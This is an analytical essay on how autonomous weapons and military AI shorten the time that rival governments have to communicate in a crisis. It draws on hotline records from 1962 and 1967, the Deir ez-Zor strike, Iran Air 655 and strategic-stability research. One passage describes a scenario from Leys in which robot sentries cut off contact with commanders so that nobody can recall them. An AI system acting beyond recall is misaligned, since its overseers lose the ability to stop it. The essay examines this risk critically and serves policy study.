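# Crisis communication and diplomacy when machines run the fighting

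## What crisis communication does, and what changes when machines run the fighting

Crisis communication is how adversary governments or militaries explain themselves, warn, ask questions and bargain when fighting threatens or has begun. They send some messages through ambassadors, letters and telephone lines, and others through what their forces do. A government that stops its fleet short of a line at sea is sending a signal, which is an act or message intended to tell the adversary something about intentions or resolve. Each side aims to keep a dispute from becoming a war, or a small war from growing, without giving up what it most wants to protect.

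To achieve this, a government needs credible assurances as well as credible threats, a point that *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. An assurance is a promise to answer restraint with restraint. An adversary who expects an attack whatever he does has no reason to hold back.

Crisis communication takes time and some control over one's own forces. Armed forces are now giving software combat tasks that people used to do, such as choosing targets, returning fire and directing units across a theatre. Since 2017 several writers have argued that this will leave governments less opportunity to talk. They write about conventional fighting between states and the danger that it turns nuclear.

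### Levels of war and degrees of human control

Military writers divide war into three levels. The tactical level consists of single engagements, such as a ship shooting down a missile or a drone attacking a vehicle. The operational level covers planning and directing many engagements across a theatre over days or weeks. At the strategic level, political leaders decide on war aims, escalation and peace. Most crisis communication passes between people at the strategic level, although a ship's captain may also radio the opposing captain. Crisis communication is very often about something that happened at the tactical level an hour or a day earlier.

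One common scheme sorts weapons by how much they do on their own. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine begins attacks while a person watches and can override them. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises. Leys, who takes this scheme from the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch, points out that a supervisor on the loop may not have time to react. The Phalanx, a gun that American warships carry as a last defence against missiles, has a setting in which it finds and fires at incoming missiles by itself, because the ship could be lost while waiting for a sailor's approval. A supervisor who cannot react in the seconds available has no real power to override the machine. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, objected to the scheme because a single system may have more freedom in one part of a mission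 than in another, and the division of labour may shift as the mission goes on.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A 2012 Pentagon directive used nearly the same definition, and Leys reads it as covering weapons with a human on the loop as well as those with none. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, define the term more narrowly. They class a ship's missile-defence gun as automatic because it sits on a fixed mount, fires at objects and repeats set actions within tight limits. They reserve "autonomous" for weapons that can operate for long periods in open surroundings and attack vehicles or buildings with people inside. They acknowledge a large grey area between the two. Some defensive systems already fire back at the source of incoming fire, which matters a good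 deal in a crisis because they are then targeting the adversary's launcher and crew rather than a missile in flight.

A decision-support system proposes targets or courses of action for a person to approve or reject, and does not carry out attacks itself. How much the person really decides depends on the pace. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, relays a report by the journalist Yuval Abraham that Israeli personnel in Gaza spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target proposed by a system called Lavender. Unlike weapons themselves, decision-support software also reaches the operational level. Leys describes a study for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which battle-management software recommends courses of action to air commanders and helps direct both human and robotic pilots, so machines influence the campaign as well as individual air fights.

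### What a crisis demands of leaders

The best-known account of what leaders must do in a crisis comes from Alexander George, an American political scientist who spent much of his career on the crises of the Cold War. In the volume *Avoiding War* (1991) he asked each side to limit its aims and its means, and then set out requirements for handling the forces themselves:

- Political leaders keep informed control of military moves, because the adversary may read a local commander's precaution as an order from the top.
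- They build pauses into the tempo of those moves, because the other side needs time to read a message, decide and answer.
- They coordinate force with diplomacy, because an aggressive patrol can cancel a conciliatory letter.
- They keep military moves in proportion to limited aims; anything beyond that is noise, in which the adversary may lose the signal.
- They avoid moves that look like preparation for a large attack, since an adversary who expects one has a reason to strike first.
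- They choose options that show a wish to negotiate, because otherwise the adversary sees nothing to gain by talking.
- They leave the opponent a way out that he can live with, because a cornered government may prefer war to humiliation.

*Crisis Management*, a set of lecture slides from Stanford University, where George taught, gives the requirement of political control as "maintain knowledge and informed control". Maintaining knowledge is the harder part. Cimbala (2011), in *Nuclear Crisis Management and “Cyberwar”*, quotes George on standing orders, which militaries write in advance and which take effect as a crisis intensifies. George thought these orders were so numerous and complex that leaders may fail to fit some critical ones to their strategy. Cimbala adds that a head of government may not realise that a higher state of alert brings looser rules on when to open fire. Leaders could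 therefore lose track of their own forces long before software controlled the firing.

### October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the usual example of these requirements at work. On 16 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy learned that American aircraft had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. He kept the discovery secret for six days while his advisers argued over an air strike, an invasion and a naval blockade. He settled on the blockade, which left the next move to Moscow. The JFK Library podcast episode *Duck and Cover* covers the final preparations before he announced it in a speech on 22 October. Kennedy consulted the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and won his support. His secretary of state gave the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, the text of the speech and a personal letter to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

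Messages between Washington and Moscow travelled slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. In JFK Library's *Black Saturday*, the historian Serhii Plokhy says that a diplomatic letter took up to 24 hours, because officials had to translate it, encrypt it, decipher it at the other end and deliver it to the White House. On 26 October Khrushchev sent a letter offering to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. It took almost eleven hours to reach the State Department by cable from the American embassy in Moscow.

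The leaders used the time to reconsider their positions as well as to calm down. By Plokhy's account, Khrushchev concluded the next morning, when no invasion had come, that the Americans had backed down. He demanded more in a new message, which he released only hours after the earlier one had reached Kennedy. The same day a Soviet battery shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and Kennedy chose not to strike back at once. According to Cimbala, days of deliberation and a clearer view of how events looked from Moscow helped persuade Kennedy's circle that publicly humiliating Khrushchev would do the United States more harm than good. Kennedy pledged publicly not to attack Cuba and agreed privately to withdraw Jupiter missiles from NATO allies. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles.

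Slowness also caused problems. According to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, reports from Navy surveillance planes took hours to arrive, so Kennedy and his advisers debated without the latest information. The official American history, the Office of the Historian's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, says Kennedy and Khrushchev struggled to understand each other's intentions despite the flurry of messages, and perhaps because of it. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963.

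The two governments could tolerate slow messages, which were not helpful in themselves, because their forces moved even more slowly. Soviet ships needed days to cross the Atlantic, and hardly anyone fired. Writers who worry about machines running the fighting draw on the 1962 crisis for this relation between the speed of fighting and the speed of communication. One crisis that ended well is poor proof that deliberation rather than luck prevented a war, but it is a good record of what leaders do when they have days to decide.

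### The argument and where it came from

Put as a chain of premises, the argument about machines runs as follows:

1. Machines fight faster than governments can confer.
2. Machines send and read signals badly.
3. Leaders may be unable to stop machines that they have already sent into action.
4. Governments can therefore settle less by talking.

Each premise concerns one or more of George's requirements. Speed removes the pauses. Poor signalling adds noise and makes it harder to coordinate force with diplomacy. A weapon that nobody can recall is, by definition, outside political control. The premises are independent of one another. A slow mine-laying submarine may be impossible to recall, while a sailor may be able to switch off a very fast air-defence gun. Someone who accepted one premise but rejected the others would accept only part of the conclusion.

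The premise about speed has its clearest early statement in Altmann and Sauer, a physicist and a political scientist. (Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and their article ends with a call for a ban.) They begin with an incentive. A remotely controlled aircraft loses time while signals travel to its operator and back, and loses more while the operator thinks, so a military that drops the link gains an edge over one that keeps it. Now suppose that two rivals in a severe political crisis have swarms of such aircraft close to each other. The control software has a split second in which to react to signs of attack, perhaps by firing before it loses its own aircraft. It might take a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. Shooting that starts this way is accidental escalation, a widening of the conflict through a malfunction, a mistake or an unauthorised act. (Where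 someone acts deliberately but does not foresee how the adversary will respond, the usual term is inadvertent escalation.)

Altmann and Sauer compare this with the false alarms of the Cold War. Early-warning systems on both sides reported nonexistent nuclear attacks, in one case because somebody had fed training tapes into the system. People caught the errors because they had between 10 and 30 minutes to check a warning of ballistic missiles, and several hours for bombers. Altmann and Sauer also draw a comparison with the New York Stock Exchange on 6 May 2010, when high-speed trading programs helped cause a price collapse and automatic "circuit breakers" suspended trading. An exchange has an authority that can impose such a rule on everyone, but rival states have no authority above them. Their only safeguard is the human check, which the race for speed removes.

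Leys, then a law student at Yale, applied that argument about how shooting starts to bargaining. He complained that the literature on autonomous weapons had almost nothing on how states behave in a crisis, and he wrote five scenarios to fill the gap. In the last, the United States and China fight in the South China Sea and destroy much of each other's satellite communications. Before losing those communications, the United States sends out a handful of autonomous submersibles with orders to sink any Chinese warship they meet. Two weeks later the United Nations brokers a ceasefire. The United States sincerely commits to it, but a submersible that has not received word of it sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials have to admit that they cannot call the others off, and China leaves the talks.

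In another of Leys's scenarios, autonomy has the opposite effect. A Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet, and Russia blames a fault in the targeting software. Leys suggests that the claim may be useful because nobody can check it, which gives governments that don't want a war a reason not to start one. He adds that leaders might still hold the weapon's owner responsible. All five scenarios are invented, so they are not evidence, but they describe the mechanisms in enough detail for others to test. In 2020 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a wargame that put human players into a crisis alongside machines.

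### Who still decides

The main doubt about the argument is that its conclusion concerns the strategic level, while machines mostly operate below it. A cabinet does not have to respond within the fraction of a second a drone may take to fire. Kennedy lost an aircraft and its pilot on 27 October 1962 and went on negotiating. Leys himself expects political leaders to keep making the strategic decisions. If he is right, machines may speed up skirmishes without changing diplomacy much.

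*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) is the fullest recent treatment of this doubt, though it mainly covers nuclear weapons. Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, finds logical arguments on both sides and no empirical evidence that could decide between them. He thinks many of the warnings assume that states will act against their own obvious interests. Leaders dislike limiting their own choices about escalation. Militaries want weapons that work and that they control, and their war plans already allow for rapid conventional defeat. Faster detection of a missile launch might even give the person who has to respond a few more minutes.

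Horowitz still takes the danger from the speed of conventional war seriously. A government that fears losing a conventional war before it can make a reasoned decision may loosen its control of nuclear weapons in advance, by planning to launch on the first warning of an attack or by giving commanders authority to fire. He expects the risk to be highest early on, when users trust a new system more than it deserves, and lower for states that are confident they could still retaliate after a nuclear attack.

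Supporters of the argument can accept that people decide on war and peace, but still question what information and options reach them. Leys notes that political leaders get both from commanders at the operational level, whose work the software changes most. Cimbala and Lowther, in *Nuclear Crisis Management for the Information Age*, warn that tools which shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it can also reduce understanding of what the strike will lead to. The rules in a weapon's software are also standing orders, so George's point about such orders applies to them. Officials set the rules beforehand, the machine carries them out in seconds, and a head of government may first hear of them when the adversary asks what they meant.

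## How fast fighting outruns an exchange of messages

When a government asks its adversary what an attack meant, someone on the other side has to find out. Reply time is the time from an incident until the government has an authoritative answer about it from the adversary. Leaders can wait for that answer before deciding what to do if the fighting moves slowly, but in fast fighting their forces will have fought many more engagements before it arrives, and some of those will need explaining too.

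### The steps of a reply

A government that wants to know whether an attack was deliberate has to get through roughly six steps:

1. Its forces detect the incident and report it.
2. Staff verify the first reports.
3. Leaders decide to call, and what to ask.
4. Operators connect the call or send the message, and the other side translates it.
5. The adversary makes its own inquiry among its own forces.
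6. The answer comes back, and someone translates that.

Verification is hard to skip because so many first reports are wrong. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a count of 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984. That is nearly three a week, and staff had to assess each one before dismissing it.

Records of the Six-Day War of June 1967, between Israel and its Arab neighbours, give unusually exact times for some of the other steps. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, an adviser telephoned President Lyndon Johnson at 4:30 a.m. on 5 June to tell him that war had broken out. Fifty-five minutes later, at 5:25, the American secretary of state sent his first message to the Soviet foreign minister.

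On June 5, 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the direct line that Washington and Moscow had set up in 1963. His *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM* (1967) reached Washington at 7:59. Typed notes on Johnson's answer, the *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967), show that he approved it at 8:47 and Moscow received it at 8:59. The exchange took 72 minutes, whereas Khrushchev's letter of October 1962 had taken almost eleven hours to travel one way.

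On 10 June, the last day of the war, Kosygin wrote three times in one morning and Johnson wrote back each time. The notes in the U.S. State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* make it possible to split each exchange into its parts, here in minutes:

| Kosygin's message sent | On the line | Translation and delivery | Johnson and his advisers decide | From approval to sending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
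| 8:48 a.m. | 4 | 13 | 25 | 9 | 51 |
| 9:44 a.m. | 8 | 13 | 45 | 8 | 74 |
| 11:31 a.m. | 3 | 9 | 11 | 4 | 27 |

Johnson and his advisers used slightly more than half of the total time to decide what to say. Kosygin's messages took only a few minutes to transmit, but one sent two days earlier took 27 minutes to arrive, according to the times in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, a collection of State Department documents. Johnson had a quick oral-style translation 16 minutes after that. The official translation was not ready until 12:35 p.m., more than two hours later, so a leader in a hurry would have had to reply before seeing the message's exact wording.

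Some of the hotline's slowness was intentional. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, explain that the designers chose a written link over a telephone because they feared hasty decisions, outbursts and mistranslation. Simon and Simon also found that when leaders write to each other directly and fast, they lose information that diplomats would have gathered through slower channels.

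The 1967 times are also close to a best case, because both leaders were already paying attention to the war and Johnson mostly had to state a position. None of the times in the table includes the fifth step, in which a government questions its own commanders about what its forces may have done.

### Twenty-seven minutes over Deir ez-Zor

On 17 September 2016, aircraft of the American-led coalition bombed a position near Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria, believing it belonged to the Islamic State. The men there were probably fighting for the Syrian government, an ally of Russia. Russian officers tried to warn the coalition over a hotline the two militaries had set up to keep their aircraft apart. According to U.S. Central Command's *U.S Air Forces Central Command completes Dayr Az Zawr investigation* (2016), 27 minutes passed while the Russians waited for an American officer they knew, and the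 coalition stopped the strikes as soon as it heard the warning.

According to Air Force Times (2016), that officer was on the other side of the base, and the Russians would not give the warning to the colonel who answered. Fifteen of the 37 strikes fell while they waited. (CNN (2016) gives the total as 32 and adds that the Russians first hung up, then called back and waited on hold.) A military spokesman told the American broadcaster VOA that the attack lasted a little under an hour, and that the coalition called it off less than five minutes after understanding what the Russians were saying. About half an hour had therefore passed before the Russians first called.

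The line worked, so better equipment would not have shortened the delay. The Russians could have shortened it by trusting whoever picked up. The investigators recommended passing critical information to any available officer.

This warning required very little from the coalition. The Russians already knew whose troops were under attack, and the coalition could stop first and investigate later. Its investigation took more than ten weeks and still could not establish with certainty who the dead and wounded were. A caller may get an attack stopped within minutes but wait weeks to learn why it happened, which is often what a government most needs to know in a crisis.

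### A worked example

Suppose a warship sinks a patrol boat, and the boat's government wants to know whether the warship's captain had orders to sink it. The durations below are invented, but the record of 1967 and 2016 suggests they are plausible.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Detect the incident and verify the first reports | 20 |
| Decide to call | 15 |
| Connect and translate | 10 |
| Wait for the adversary's own inquiry | 45 |
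| Receive and translate the answer | 10 |
| Reply time | 100 |

The number of engagements fought before a reply arrives is the reply time divided by the interval between engagements. If a reply takes 100 minutes and the two sides fight one engagement every 30 minutes, they will fight three before it arrives. If they fight one every two minutes, they will fight 50.

Halving the time needed to connect and translate would save five minutes out of 100, or two to three engagements out of 50. Faster telephones barely help in this example because connecting and translating take only ten of the 100 minutes. Halving the adversary's inquiry would save 22 minutes. To get back to three engagements at the faster pace, the two governments would have to finish everything in about six minutes, but Johnson's quickest decision on 10 June 1967 took eleven minutes on its own.

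Forces can reach a pace of one engagement every two minutes with people planning and approving the strikes. At Deir ez-Zor, the coalition carried out 15 strikes in 27 minutes, or one every 108 seconds. Fighting could therefore outrun messages before anyone automated it. Automation changes how long forces can sustain such a pace and in how many places at once, and in exchanges between machines the interval may shrink from minutes to seconds. Reply times cannot shrink to match, because people need some minimum time to think and to question a commander.

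### Speed and growth

A clash may consist of 50 shots in ten minutes and then end, so a large number of engagements does not mean that a conflict is growing. Whether it grows depends on how many further engagements each one provokes on average. This average, called R here, is similar to a number epidemiologists use for infections.

If R is 0.8, ten engagements provoke eight more, those eight provoke about six, and the fighting dies out. A single engagement leads to five in all, counting itself (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5). If R is 1.2, each round of fighting is a fifth larger than the last, and after ten rounds the rate has risen about sixfold (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2).

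Speed determines how long a round takes, and therefore how soon a clash grows or fades, but whether it grows at all depends on R. With R at 1.2 and rounds of 30 minutes, the sixfold increase takes five hours. A government with a reply time of 100 minutes has its answer after three rounds, when the fighting has grown by about 70 per cent, and can still act on it. With rounds of two minutes, the sixfold increase takes 20 minutes, and the government is still deciding whether to call. If R is 0.8, however, the same speed is harmless or even welcome, because the fighting falls to about a tenth of its first rate in 20 minutes.

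R is a way of thinking about escalation, and nobody can measure it in a real battle. It would also change as forces ran out of missiles and commanders changed their orders, and the loss of one large ship may provoke a stronger response than the loss of ten drones. The distinction is still useful for judging particular weapons. A ship's gun that destroys a missile in flight kills nobody and gives the adversary little new reason to retaliate. But if both sides have systems that automatically fire back at the launcher, and each shot draws one in return, R is already 1 before any person has reacted. Altmann and Sauer's comparison with the stock market of 2010 concerns this kind of feedback between programs.

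Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, use the engineering term "tight coupling" for a system in which one action directly causes another with little slack, meaning time, a clear view of what is happening and a chance for people to step in. They argue that automation can both tighten the coupling and quicken the system's pace. In the example, a military could raise R and shorten the rounds with the same purchase.

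A convincing explanation or assurance lowers R, because a government that believes the sinking was a mistake has less reason to retaliate. Until the answer arrives, R depends on the rules each side gave its forces and software beforehand. A country that expects slow replies therefore has good reason to write rules under which a clash fades by itself.

### Why militaries accept the speed

The Phalanx, a ship's gun, has an automatic setting because an incoming missile can leave too little time for a person to decide whether to fire. As an illustration in round figures, a missile flying at 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, would arrive 67 seconds after the ship's radar first detected it 20 kilometres away. The gun could hit it only in about the final two kilometres, which would take the missile roughly seven seconds to cover. An officer therefore has to make the decision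 earlier, when switching on the automatic setting, without knowing what will come.

Few people object to automating a gun that shoots at missiles for the sake of speed, but the same pressure spreads to weapons that do more than defend. Horowitz and colleagues expect an autonomous aircraft to react faster than a piloted one, which could make it better at avoiding air defences and winning air fights. Many such small advantages could add up to a faster tempo at the operational level, and an opponent still working at human pace would have to speed up or fall behind. Robert Work, a former American deputy defense secretary, expected algorithms to push warfare to "machine speed". Some Chinese scholars have written of a "battlefield singularity", a point at which fighting moves faster than people can decide.

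At the operational level, commanders also have more information than their staff can review. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which Horowitz and colleagues call the department's first use of "AI" technology, processed drone video because there was too much for analysts to watch. Battle-management software then matches the targets found with the aircraft, guns and crews available to attack them. When software finds targets faster, the people who approve and assign them become the bottleneck, which gives commanders a reason to automate part of that work too.

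The strike at Deir ez-Zor shows how speed can lead militaries to misidentify targets. U.S. Central Command distinguishes "deliberate" targeting, which takes days or weeks, from an accelerated process for targets that appear suddenly. The coalition had mixed the two. Early in the process someone labelled the men as Islamic State fighters, and that label influenced all the later analysis. Staff on duty also missed chances to point out contrary evidence. The investigators called the misidentification reasonable given the compressed timeline. A faster process can therefore cause an incident that governments must explain to each other, and also leave them less time to do so.

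Each side's choice to automate also depends on the other's. Horowitz and colleagues note in a footnote that automation that speeds up action could strengthen deterrence and give leaders more time if only one side has it, but could do harm if both sides react at machine speed. They refer to what Schelling called the "premium on haste", the advantage of acting first. Given the edge in speed that Altmann and Sauer described, each military will probably automate even if it would prefer that neither did.

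### Iran Air 655

Radio warnings sent over several minutes can fail to prevent a mistaken attack even when people are in charge throughout. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that both civilian and military aircraft used. It was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on its way to Dubai, but the cruiser's crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They sent repeated radio warnings over the next few minutes and got no reply. About seven minutes after take-off, the ship fired two missiles with the captain's authorisation, killing all 290 people on board the airliner.

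The crew had sent most of the warnings on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. The others went out on a civilian emergency frequency, but they addressed an unidentified aircraft, so the pilots may not have realised the ship meant them. The men in the ship's control room treated the silence as a sign of hostility. They also believed the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's combat system had recorded it climbing. The Navy's investigation found the equipment had worked properly and attributed the error largely to stress and the crew's expectation of an attack.

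The Vincennes case shows that sending a message for several minutes is no use if the other side cannot hear it or does not know who it is meant for. A faster weapon would have left even less time to try another frequency. The case is poor evidence that machines cause such failures. A program that held fire against any climbing aircraft might have spared the airliner, but one that fired at any unidentified aircraft that ignored several warnings would also have shot it down, perhaps sooner.

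In other accidents, people trusted equipment that was wrong. Horowitz and colleagues recount how American operators of Patriot, an air-defence missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The operators had the final say over firing, but they believed incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". This tendency to defer to a machine over one's own judgement is called automation bias.

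### Leaders can still decline to escalate

Iran's government complained to the United Nations about the airliner but did not go to war with the United States over it. About two weeks later, it accepted a ceasefire in its long war with Iraq. The main reply to the argument about speed is that leaders usually show this kind of restraint. Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war, and they write that accidents have often raised tension between countries without leading to escalation. In the worked example's terms, R for accidents has stayed below 1 once an incident reached the political level.

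Kempkey and colleagues make the same observation about the Cold War, when dozens of proxy wars produced no direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They doubt that this shows the danger was low. In their view, the superpowers managed a continuously high risk with the help of four things:

- channels of communication that they had built up over decades;
- decision times of "hours rather than seconds";
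- some distance between a patron and the forces it supported;
- a shared understanding of nuclear red lines.

Of the four factors, automated fighting most directly threatens decision times. Because the record contains no failures, nobody can tell from it how much each factor contributed, or whether the other three would be enough. Kempkey and colleagues are therefore cautious. They judge it "somewhat likely" that the ability to calm a conflict will deteriorate, but accept that better tools for communication and early warning could offset or reverse this.

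A leader with the authority to hold back may still use it badly under pressure. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgement and slower, more deliberate thinking. Speed pushes people towards the quick kind. Other technologies, such as hypersonic missiles, also make war faster, but Horowitz thinks AI differs because users may be overconfident in it and hand over their judgement at the same time. Horowitz and his co-authors also worried in 2019 that a government could fall so far behind the pace of battle that it could no longer recognise an imminent defeat.

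A leader who waits 100 minutes for an explanation also faces a different situation from the one he asked about. After three engagements, he may have lost one ship and can treat the loss as an accident. After 50, he may have lost a squadron, his public may know about it, and an explanation of the first sinking will not cover the rest. He can still stop, but doing so is harder, and how much harder depends on what the machines have destroyed. A government can stop almost as easily as before if 50 drones have been shot down over empty sea, but the loss of a few crewed ships may make stopping harder.

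### Whether machines can buy time

The other reply is that automation can give leaders more time. Horowitz and colleagues suggest several ways it might do so. Software that interprets large amounts of sensor data could show leaders what an adversary's forces are doing almost as it happens, so they need not assume the worst. An adversary who knows he is visible also has less to gain from a surprise attack. More resilient communications would keep orders and messages moving when the enemy jams or attacks the network. Automated defences could protect the warning and command systems.

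These gains apply to particular steps of a reply. Better sensors shorten detection and verification. Machine translation could shorten the fourth and sixth steps, though a government would probably still want a person to check the wording. Weapons that record what they fired at, and why, might shorten the adversary's inquiry, the longest step in the worked example, because a commander with a good log has less need to find and question an exhausted crew. The log would help only if it survived and reached headquarters, and if the other government believed what its adversary chose to tell it.

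A computer that processes information quickly can still make leaders more anxious. In the late Cold War the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, ran a program called VRYAN to warn of when the United States might gain decisive superiority. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to feed it reports that matched what Soviet leaders already feared, and its output then reinforced those fears.

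The wording of an automated warning matters too. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported the launch of five American missiles with its highest level of confidence, and a large red screen flashed the words "launch" and "missile strike". The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, put the odds that the warning was real at 50-50 and reported a malfunction. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that blind trust would have been less likely if the system had displayed only what it measured, a flash. The officer would then have needed an extra step to interpret the flash. Letting the software draw the conclusion saves that step, but it also removes a chance for a person to notice that the conclusion is wrong.

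Perimeter, a Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, was meant to give leaders more time to decide. Accounts differ on how automatic it was and whether it ever entered service. In the version that Horowitz and colleagues give, the leadership would activate it during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it could not reach the General Staff, it would wait between 15 minutes and an hour, then pass launch authority to officers in a bunker. It was reportedly intended to reassure Soviet leaders that retaliation was certain even if they were killed, so they could wait to see whether an attack was real instead of launching on an ambiguous warning.

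*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Perimeter as a precedent for automating launch decisions, an option that might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Both readings can be right, since Perimeter gave leaders more time early in a crisis by reducing human control at the end. A false detection at the wrong moment would have made this reassuring system dangerous.

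In conventional fighting, the minutes that machines save give leaders more time to decide only if militaries don't use them to fire sooner. Suppose a ship's improved sensors detect an approaching aircraft five minutes earlier. The commander can use that time to try another radio frequency and call his superior, or he can fire five minutes sooner, while the aircraft is farther away. If he expects the adversary to fire early, he has a strong reason to do the same.

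## How machines change what military moves tell the other side

While a government waits for an answer from its adversary, it watches the adversary's forces. Both sides know this, so in a crisis they move ships, aircraft and troops partly for the other to see. Schelling writes in *The Art of Commitment* that the hardest part of deterrence is communicating one's own intentions. Governments have bluffed, and they have made sincere threats and then changed their minds. An adversary therefore has good reason to doubt a threat made without risk or sacrifice.

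### Why adversaries believe costly moves

A government that says it will fight for a disputed islet may mean it, or may be bluffing in the hope of winning the islet, so the words alone tell the adversary little. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways of making a threat more convincing. A government can sink costs by spending money on something like a mobilisation before it knows how the crisis will end, or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it backs down. A leader can tie their hands by making a threat in public, because voters may punish a retreat. Political scientists call that punishment "audience costs", and it makes some threats more believable than others. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea of tying one's own hands to Schelling's work in the 1950s.

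*Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) gives the calculation behind a threat of war. Let *p* be a government's chance of winning the war, *v* the value it puts on the islet and *c* what the war would cost it. The government is willing to fight if *pv* is greater than *c*, or equivalently if *v* is greater than *c/p*. A government that threatens war but values the islet less than that is bluffing.

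Suppose that a threat always wins the islet without a fight if the adversary believes it. A bluffer would then gain less than *c/p*, where *c* is the cost of war and *p* is the chance of winning it, so it would not make a threat that cost this much, but a government willing to fight would. If *p* is 0.5 and *c* is 4, a convincing signal has to cost 8 in the same units.

Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either kind of signal, but he acknowledged that some real leaders do. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) offers a partial explanation. Mobilising troops costs money but also improves the chance of winning, and a model that includes both effects allows bluffing. Quek's experiments in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* still found that signals gained credibility when their costs were high. A costly move is therefore good evidence of resolve, though it does not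 prove it.

Promises of restraint are harder to support in this way. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States might reassure rivals who fear that it will gain overwhelming power from AI. They doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country gained from it. Intentions may also change with new leaders or a shift in the balance of power. A government may therefore have to do something visible, such as pulling ships back, for an adversary to believe its assurance.

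### Patrols with nobody on board

Autonomous weapons can lower the cost of both war and signaling. Sterbenz and Trager argue that the effect depends on the opponent. A strong state facing a weak one can limit the fighting to machines, which lowers its cost of war. If that cost falls from 4 to 0.5 in the example, a convincing signal needs to cost only 1. A few drones at the border may then be enough, because the weak state knows how little an attack would cost the strong one.

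If the opponent can bomb the other side's cities, however, the cost of war stays at 4 and a convincing signal still costs 8, so sending drones at a cost of 1 would not be convincing. Sterbenz and Trager expect governments in this position to keep putting soldiers at risk on purpose. They think a willingness to risk lives will become stronger evidence of resolve as machines take over more of the fighting.

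The standard example is a tripwire force, a small body of troops stationed near a border, too weak to stop an invasion but certain to suffer deaths that would draw their country into the war. Leys quotes Schelling's explanation that such soldiers matter because "they can die". In Leys's third scenario, a report to Congress recommends replacing American soldiers on the border between the two Koreas with robot sentries. Because robots cannot die, South Korean leaders might doubt that the United States would still fight for them and might build their own nuclear weapons.

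Leys considers one way to restore the commitment. The United States could program the machines to attack if enough North Korean troops crossed the border, and to cut off communication with American commanders at that moment so that nobody could call them back. This would bind a president very firmly, but a software fault or a large North Korean exercise could then start a war.

Even a strong state may find some signals harder to send. According to Sterbenz and Trager, diplomatic messages are usually convincing because sending them is risky. A demand, for example, may drive other countries to unite against the state that makes it. A state that can win easily risks little, so its private messages reveal little about its intentions. It may then depend more on a reputation for carrying out threats, which gives both sides a reason to fight when they would otherwise settle. When a state can fight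 with few losses, it also becomes worthwhile to threaten war over minor disputes that the state would once have ignored.

War on the Rocks' *Freedom of Navigation Operations* argues for using uncrewed vessels on voyages by which the United States contests other countries' claims to the sea, because if one collides with another in an unplanned encounter, the damage is to metal and electronics. That is a good argument if the voyage is mainly a legal objection. But a ship with nobody on board is less persuasive if Washington also wants to show allies that it would risk a fight.

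The symbolic value of an uncrewed vessel is unsettled because, as Dunley (2024) finds in *Small Mobile Pieces of National Sovereignty*, operators and adversaries are still working out how to regard such vessels. In August 2022 an Iranian ship towed away a Saildrone, a small uncrewed craft belonging to the U.S. Navy, and an Iranian destroyer took two more the next month. According to AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, the United States insisted that the craft were its sovereign property, and Iran eventually returned them. By seizing an uncrewed vessel, a government can test an adversary's reaction without taking prisoners.

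### Fewer deaths and more incidents

Leys's second scenario is about how people react when they lose a machine. China announces that it will police the airspace over disputed islands in the South China Sea. The United States rejects this and sends patrols. On one patrol, a Chinese drone harasses an American F-35 fighter flying with four autonomous aircraft. The software on one of the four aircraft classifies the fighter as in danger. The drone is too close to shoot at, so the aircraft rams it. Each government accuses the other of recklessness.

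Leys thinks both governments would be less likely to escalate than if a pilot had died. A leader who does not respond to the loss of a machine has no grieving family to answer to. He compares the American public's outrage when Iran detained ten US sailors in January 2016 with the much smaller reaction when China seized a US Navy underwater drone that December.

The same calm may encourage leaders to send patrols they would not have sent with crews. In the scenario, both governments respond to the collision by flying more uncrewed patrols. Leys concludes that such crises may become "more likely but less dangerous".

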